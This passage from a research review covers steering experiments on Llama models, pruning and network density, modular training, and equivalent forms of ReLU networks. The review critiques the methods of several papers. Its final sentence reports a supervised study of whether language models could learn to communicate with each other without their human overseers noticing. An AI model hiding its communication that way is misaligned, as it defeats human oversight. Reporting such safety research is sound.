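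Earlier steering experiments had dealt with single behaviours or narrow topics. Van der Weij and colleagues expected broad skills such as coding to be harder to steer. Coding might consist of narrower skills with no common direction in the model's activations. It also probably shares activations with other abilities, so steering against it should do more damage to those abilities. They call this damage the *alignment tax*.

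They compared code in general with Python alone, using Llama 2 7B Chat. They ran the model on 5,000 samples each of text, code and Python, and averaged the residual stream at the last token of each sample. The vector they added was

c · (μ_text − μ_code),

where the two μ are the averages and c sets the strength. Subtracting one average from the other also removes their common offset, as in mean-centring. As a control, they shuffled the entries of each vector, which keeps the size of the change but scrambles its direction.

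With light steering, accuracy fell 10% on code and 3% on text. With stronger steering at layer 15, it fell 40% on code and 20% on text. The results for Python were similar, which went against the hypothesis that the narrower skill would be easier to remove cleanly. At some of the less effective layers, the real vectors did little better than the shuffled ones. At layer 0, the vector meant to weaken coding improved it, and the paper offers only a speculative explanation.

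Van der Weij and colleagues considered two reasons for the similar results. The Python vector and the general code vector might distort the model equally, but the Python activations were less spread out, which counts against this. Alternatively, Python might make up much of the code that Llama 2 learned from, so that the two tests measured nearly the same skill. Nobody outside Meta can check this, because the training data are private. Because this is a serious possibility, the experiment provides little evidence about whether broader skills are harder to steer, though it does show that steering can weaken a broad skill. They suggest repeating the experiment with other programming languages.

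Van der Weij and colleagues also report that selective pruning was substantially more effective. For a 20% loss on text, pruning removed about 80% of OPT-6.7B's accuracy on code, compared with 40% for steering on Llama 2. The gap is large, though the figures come from different models. They add that it is unclear whether a 20% fall in next-token accuracy on code would make a model with risky coding abilities any safer. The same doubt applies to the pruning results.

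### Steering several behaviours at once

For the second half of the paper they used *contrastive activation addition*, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, had introduced three months earlier. It starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. The model reads each question twice, once with each answer letter attached. The steering vector is the average difference in activations at that letter:

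v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, other answer)].

Only the letter differs within a pair, so everything else about the question cancels out. The answer that matches the behaviour has to be A about as often as B, or the vector will partly represent the letter. Braun and colleagues later found that this method gave very uneven results across 36 behaviours.

Van der Weij and colleagues used five sets of about 1,000 questions each, on agreeableness, opposition to immigration, myopia, wealth-seeking and political sycophancy (agreeing with the user's politics). A typical myopia question offers an 8% chance of $100 today or a 12% chance of $200 in a month. They made each vector from 500 questions and scored the model by how often its answers matched the behaviour. They discarded settings at which more than 5% of answers were invalid or more than 95% were identical, since the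 answers of a model that always picks A no longer depend on the questions.

Applied one at a time, the vectors worked in both directions for four behaviours but had almost no effect on sycophancy. Van der Weij and colleagues contrast this with the earlier work and attribute it to their purely political questions. But Panickssery and colleagues had also struggled to steer sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. In their 13-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of a sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself) raised that behaviour's score from 0.57 to 0.83. Their clearer sycophancy results came from open-ended answers.

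Van der Weij and colleagues then tried eight ways of steering with all five vectors merged into one. They took the sum or the mean, with or without weighting each vector by its best individual strength, and either added or subtracted the result. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction, but one of the subtracted merges made the model more myopic. Wealth-seeking hardly changed. Opposition to immigration generally fell when they added the merged vector and rose when they subtracted it, the reverse of what they wanted.

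They attribute this to the changed direction of the combined vector, but two details of the design may also have contributed. The mean of five vectors is a fifth of their sum, so some merges may have been too weak. In the weighted merges for subtraction at layer 15, the sycophancy vector had the largest multiplier, 5, although it barely worked by itself. The others had multipliers between 0.5 and 2.

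As an alternative to merging the vectors, they injected each one at a different layer, with myopia at layer 11, wealth-seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and opposition to immigration at 15, all scaled by one common strength. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they had individually. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and unreliably, and sycophancy still did not respond. At moderate strengths, general next-token accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points. The comparison favoured this method, because they tried it at 81 strengths and each merge at only one.

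They had worried that a vector at layer 11 would change the activations that the vector at layer 12 acts on, but concluded that such interactions did not matter much. The results do not rule out these interactions, because the two behaviours that worked came first in the order and the two unreliable ones came last. Changing the order would have shown whether position was the cause.

### Later tests of combined steering

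In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) consider this interaction the main problem. Researchers normally compute each vector from an unsteered model, so a later vector is applied to activations unlike those it was computed from. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues instead compute each later vector from a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already steered by the earlier vectors. On Llama 3 8B, this produced several personality traits at once, while vectors computed separately soon made the text incoherent.

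*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for separately computed vectors. In tests on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, such vectors could combine well if each was injected at the layer and strength that suited it. They combined more reliably when they were nearly perpendicular, so that adding one barely changed how far the activations pointed along another. The 2024 experiment assigned its five behaviours to five neighbouring layers and used one common strength, so it may have understated how well separate injection can work.

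The most direct retest is *SYNC*, by Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026). They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B towards three or four traits at once and measured how steeply each trait rose with the steering strength. Separate injection beat an averaged vector in 11 of 14 comparisons on Llama but only 6 of 14 on Mistral, so the 2024 finding held much better on a newer Llama model than on a model from another family. Their own method, which chooses a layer for each vector again at every token, came first in 21 of the 28 comparisons. Most of its gain, though, came from adding an averaged vector at every layer while the model read the prompt, and less came from changing each vector's layer.

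Multiple-choice answers also cannot show whether a steered model still writes sensibly. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, had two models write in combinations of styles and scored the text from 0 to 100 for style and coherence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53 for style and 48 for coherence when they injected two vectors at separate layers. It scored 49 and 88 when they scaled the vectors to equal length and injected their average at layer 20. On Qwen 2.5 7B, separate injection scored lower on both measures. Every method became less effective as they added vectors, and with four, most either left style unchanged or made it worse.

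The small alignment tax reported in 2024 looks less certain for similar reasons. Panickssery and colleagues had also found little effect on MMLU scores, but *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) cites later studies that found losses in both accuracy and output quality.

Van der Weij and colleagues expected better results from giving each vector its own strength. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, go further by training small gates that adjust each vector's strength to the model's current activations and the other vectors in use. The gates beat constant strengths across a range of models and languages, and also beat prompting, but they require extra training that simple steering vectors avoid.

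## Network size, modular training and supervision, from 2023 to the present

In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) used pruning to test whether a network with more weights than its task requires uses the spare ones or leaves them idle. They compare using the spare weights to Parkinson's law, the idea that office work expands to fill the time available. Selective pruning, by contrast, deletes neurons to remove a skill. Schoots and Alex Jackson contributed equally to the paper, and both of Schoots's doctoral supervisors were co-authors.

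### Do wider networks use their extra weights?

They trained small image classifiers at several widths, from a tenth of the default number of units per layer to five times the default. They then pruned each trained network in a loop:

1. In every layer, set the 2% of weights closest to zero to exactly zero.
2. Measure accuracy on held-back images.
3. Repeat until no weights are left, without any retraining.

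The *effective density* is the share of weights left when accuracy first falls by more than 5%. Pruning methods often retrain the network between steps, which lets it settle into a more compact solution. Schoots and colleagues did not retrain the network because they wanted to measure the solution it had originally learned.

Their null hypothesis was that the number of weights a network needs does not change with its width. This could be true, because a wide network can copy any narrow one by setting its extra weights to zero. The default fully connected network, trained on the MNIST digits, kept 43.3% of its 266,200 weights, or about 115,000. A network five times as wide has 1,931,000 weights, so if it also needed 115,000, its effective density would be 6%. It actually kept 32.2%, or about 622,000, which is more than the total in an unpruned network of twice the default width.

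The extra weights did not improve performance, since all the fully connected networks trained until they reached the same loss. The narrowest kept only about 17,000 weights after pruning. The table shows the average effective densities for all four kinds of network. The convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and the residual networks, which have shortcuts around some layers, trained on CIFAR-10. SGD, Adam and Adagrad are three rules for adjusting weights during training.

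| Width relative to default | Fully connected (SGD) | Convolutional (Adam) | Convolutional (Adagrad) | Residual (SGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.6% | 77.8% | 55.8% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.7% | 54.0% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| 1 | 43.3% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 39.0% | 36.4% | 29.5% | 54.4% |
| 5 | 32.2% | – | – | – |

The results clearly contradict the null hypothesis for all four kinds of network. But the paper's summary, that the share of prunable weights is "largely invariant to model size", fits some kinds much better than others. Density, the share of weights in use, was nearly constant in the residual networks. In the fully connected ones it fell by more than half from the narrowest to the widest, as the total number of weights rose 81-fold and the number in use rose about 37-fold.

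Schoots and colleagues note that widening a fully connected network adds relatively more weights than widening a residual one. This cannot explain much of the difference, because doubling the default width multiplies the weights by 2.2 in the fully connected networks and by 2.0 in the residual ones. In the convolutional networks it multiplies them by 3.9, yet with Adagrad their density hardly changed from half the default width upwards. With Adam, the convolutional networks became steadily less dense as they widened, so the optimizer seems to matter too.

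Earlier work gave some reason to expect that wide networks would use many of their weights. Ramanujan and colleagues had searched untrained networks with random weights for parts that could already classify images, and the best parts contained about half of the weights. They suggested this was because there are more subsets of that size than of any other. Four weights, for example, can form six different pairs but only four subsets of a single weight. If training finds an arbitrary solution that works, that solution will seldom be one of the rare small ones.

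### Three possible explanations

Schoots and colleagues tested whether the starting weights determine the density. Every width starts with the same proportion of small weights, and training might leave those weights small and unimportant. They compared the smallest 40% of weights before training with the smallest 40% afterwards. By chance, they write, the overlap should be 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The overlap was above 16% in every layer of the convolutional networks trained with Adam, but below 16% in the first two layers of most of the fully connected networks. They concluded that the starting weights may play a role in the convolutional networks but do not explain the density of the fully connected ones.

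The 16% chance level is the share of *all* weights that two random sets of 40% would have in common. On that measure the overlap can never exceed 40%, but the paper reports overlaps of up to 59.6%. If the figures instead give the share of initially small weights that stayed small, chance would be 40%, and only the first three of the convolutional networks' five layers would exceed it. The evidence for this explanation is therefore weaker than it looks. A separate comparison also counts against it. Glorot and He initialization, two standard ways of drawing the starting weights, led to only slightly different densities, with He somewhat higher.

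Another possibility is that wide networks learn a different function, one that takes more weights to carry out. To check this, Schoots and colleagues recorded which held-out images each network classified correctly and plotted networks with similar records close together. The widest fully connected networks formed a cluster while the narrowest were scattered, which gives the idea some support. They saw no clear pattern for the convolutional networks. They call the method crude. It ignores how confident each network was, and the fully connected networks were all over 90% accurate, so their records could differ on few images.

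Wide networks might also have more specialized neurons, each responding to one thing instead of several. Schoots and colleagues relied on a 2022 study by Park, who found that doubling the width made neurons more specialized with Adam and Adagrad but had mixed effects with SGD. Specialization is therefore a poor explanation for the results from the fully connected and residual networks, which were trained with SGD. Schoots and colleagues regard all three explanations as unsettled.

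Effective density also depends on the pruning method. A weight's size may not reflect its importance, so a better search might find a much smaller part of the network that works just as well. Each step also removes the same share of every layer, so a single layer that tolerates little pruning can end the process early, even if the others could lose many more weights. The figures are therefore best read as upper limits on how much of a network is needed. Schoots and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement with the search method that Ramanujan and colleagues used.

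### Training networks to split into modules

A trained network that spreads its work over many weights is hard to analyze. To explain networks, researchers often look for *circuits*, the small sets of connections that carry out one task, but in large networks these quickly become complicated. Satvik Golechha led an attempt to make the analysis easier by training a network to divide into modules that barely interact, so that people can study each one separately.

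This work first appeared as *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024). The much longer second version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), has a more cautious title because better comparisons overturned one of the two main findings.

Both start by dividing the neurons on each side of a layer into groups and pairing the groups up as modules. *Clusterability* is the share of the layer's squared weights that lies inside the modules:

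C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² for i and j in the same module) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² for all i and j).

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight between input neuron i and output neuron j. For example, if a layer has two modules, each with one input and one output, and the weights are 3 within modules and 1 between them, then C = (9 + 9) / (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 18/20 = 0.9. The 2024 version did not square the weights, so it would give 6/8 = 0.75. Squaring penalizes large connections between modules more heavily and stops positive and negative weights from cancelling.

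During training, the network then minimizes

loss = prediction error − λC,

where λ sets how much modularity counts relative to accuracy. The idea had a precedent. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, had also trained networks to be more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy. They had found that ordinary trained networks are often more clusterable than random ones. By the new measure, however, ordinary networks are hardly modular at all. When Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find the two best modules in a CIFAR-10 network, C was about 0.6, and random groups would give 0.5.

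Modular training raises C quickly. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, C with four modules rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. The choice of which neurons to group together made little difference, so Golechha and colleagues divided each layer into four equal blocks and let training redistribute the computation.

### What the modules do

The 2024 version reports a clusterability of 0.99 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy similar to the original network's. It gives an accuracy above 95% for every class, but this figure probably refers to the training images, because a network this small would normally do far worse on new ones.

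In 2024, Golechha and colleagues switched modules on and off to see what each one does. They counted a module as sufficient for a class, such as trucks, if the network could still recognize that class with only that module on, and as necessary if the network could no longer recognize it with only that module off. One module was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks, and others seemed to handle other classes. They took this as evidence that modular training produces specialized modules.

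That version did not include the same test on an ordinary network. The 2025 version did, and arbitrary blocks of the ordinary network's neurons also specialized in particular classes. Golechha and colleagues therefore concluded that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They suggest that they may have looked for specialization at the wrong level of detail. For example, the modules may handle subtasks smaller than recognizing a whole class of object.

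The other finding, that modular networks have smaller circuits, remained. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers removed connections one by one as long as the network could still recognize the class, then counted the weights left. The ordinary network's circuits had 61% more weights than the modular network's on average, ranging from 33% to 90% more depending on the class. On MNIST, the average difference was about 38%.

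The circuits may be smaller simply because modular training pushes weights between modules towards zero, leaving fewer weights for a circuit to contain. Golechha and colleagues reject this explanation because, by their count, only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, about 0.4%, run between modules. But 1,024 is the number inside the modules. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 weights, and with four equal modules 3,072 of them run between modules. More importantly, the circuits contain only about 1% of the network's weights or less, so the loss of 3,072 weights could account for much of the difference in size. The smaller circuits may still be useful to people reading them, but they are not good evidence that modular training has reorganized the network's computation.

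The clearest success was on modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. A one-layer transformer solved the task completely while every part of the network became fully modular. It also seemed to use the same method, based on sine and cosine waves, that earlier researchers had found in ordinary networks trained on this task. Modularity therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least on a task this small and regular.

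The results for language models are much less clear. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text and made its feed-forward layers modular. They then took the examples that the whole model got right and tested each of one layer's four modules alone. The paper gives two opposite readings of the same figure. According to the main text, only one or two modules can solve most examples in the modular model, while three or four can often do so in an ordinary one. According to an appendix, the figure counts the modules that *fail* on their own, which would mean that three of the modular model's four modules can often solve an example alone. In another test, single modules of the modular GPT-2 failed on about 80% of examples, which fits neither reading easily. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the GPT-2 experiment cannot show whether modular training makes language models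 easier to understand.

The largest model they tried, Gemma with 1 billion parameters, did worse on chemistry questions after modular training than after ordinary fine-tuning. There was hardly any specialization in its modules or in those of an ordinary model. They measured circuit sizes only in the small image networks, because removing connections one at a time is too slow for larger ones. The one apparent benefit of modular training therefore remains untested in language models. Gemma's loss of accuracy suggests that modular training may reduce accuracy more in larger models, as they had predicted in the 2024 version.

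### Equivalent forms of networks

Schoots has also worked on rewriting a network so that it computes exactly the same function, with the aim of making it easier for people to analyse. This work is more pure mathematics than experiment.

In *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023), Mattia Villani, a fellow researcher at King's, and Schoots proved that any ReLU network, however deep, can be rewritten with just three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). ReLU is a common function that turns negative sums into zero. A network that uses it divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which gives the size of x without its sign, has two regions, with the formula x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones.

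The first layer of the new network checks which side of each boundary the input is on. The second has one neuron for each region, which is zero only if the input is in that region. The third computes every region's formula and subtracts infinity times that region's neuron, counting infinity times zero as zero. For x = 3 in the example above, the neuron for the positive region is 0 and the one for the negative region is 3. The positive formula gives 3 − ∞ · 0 = 3. The negative one gives −3 − ∞ · 3, which is minus infinity. ReLU turns this into zero, so only the correct answer, 3, is left. A very large number could not replace infinity, because an input can be so close to a boundary that the neuron for the wrong region is almost zero.

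The new form lists everything the network can do, so one can check whether two networks agree on all inputs, not just on test examples. One can also calculate exactly how much each input contributes to an answer, which researchers normally have to estimate. The proof holds for networks of any size, but the conversion is practical only for very small ones because the number of on-off patterns to search can double with every added neuron. For random networks with only five or six neurons in each of the first two layers, the conversion took about 100 seconds on an ordinary computer. The usual training method also cannot adjust the infinite weights, though it can adjust the weights that hold each region's formula.

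Golechha and colleagues use the same regions to argue that modular networks are simpler. They count the possible on-off patterns in a modular layer by adding up those of its modules, but modules that read separate inputs switch on and off independently, so the counts should be multiplied. For example, three neurons that each read their own input have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, while adding would give 6. They also claim that a modular layer can hold exponentially fewer features, but this is true only if each feature stays inside one module, which they did not test.

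In *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025) show how to convert ReLU networks into Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) and back. In a KAN, each connection has its own learned curve instead of a single weight, and the neurons only add up the results. The conversion applies when the curves consist of straight segments. The inventors of KANs argued in 2024 that people can read these networks more easily, though they typically train about ten times more slowly.

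To turn a curve into ReLU units, one starts with its first slope and adds a unit wherever the slope changes. Suppose a curve passes through zero with slope 1, steepens to 3 at x = 2 and becomes flat at x = 5. Its formula is

x + 2 · ReLU(x − 2) − 3 · ReLU(x − 5).

At x = 6 this gives 6 + 8 − 3 = 11, the correct height. The weights printed in the general proof contain a mistake. They only add ReLU outputs, so they cannot produce a curve that keeps falling. Moving the slopes to the output weights and measuring the first segment backwards from the first bend fixes this without adding neurons. The converted network is very wide. A KAN with 10 neurons per layer and five segments per curve becomes a ReLU network with up to 500 neurons per layer and mostly zero weights.

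Converting a ReLU network to a KAN is easier than the reverse, since a weight followed by ReLU is already a curve with two straight segments. Schoots and colleagues suggest training a ReLU network, which is faster, and then converting it to a KAN to understand it better. But this conversion only moves the existing weights and ReLU functions onto the connections, so it is doubtful that the result would be easier to read, and the paper includes no experiment on this. They also conclude that a KAN can divide its inputs into more regions than a ReLU network with the same number of parameters. That comparison uses upper limits on the number of regions, and real networks may have far fewer.

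### Supervising other researchers

Several of these projects, and Teun van der Weij's paper on steering several behaviours, came out of supervision. Schoots also worked with students on *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), which Hugo Fry led. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in a model's activations that represents whether a statement is true, without using labelled statements. It relies on a statement and its negation not both being true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Fry and his co-authors proposed a different training target with an adjustable setting. At one value it found nearly the same direction as the original method, and at another it seemed slightly more accurate.

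Golechha did the 2024 work on modularity as a scholar in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for a few months of full-time research. Niels uit de Bos, who was third author on the KAN paper, also listed MATS as his affiliation. In 2024 Schoots also supervised a team at LASR Labs, a London programme in which small groups spend a few months writing an AI safety paper together. The team studied whether language models could learn to communicate with each other without their human overseers noticing.
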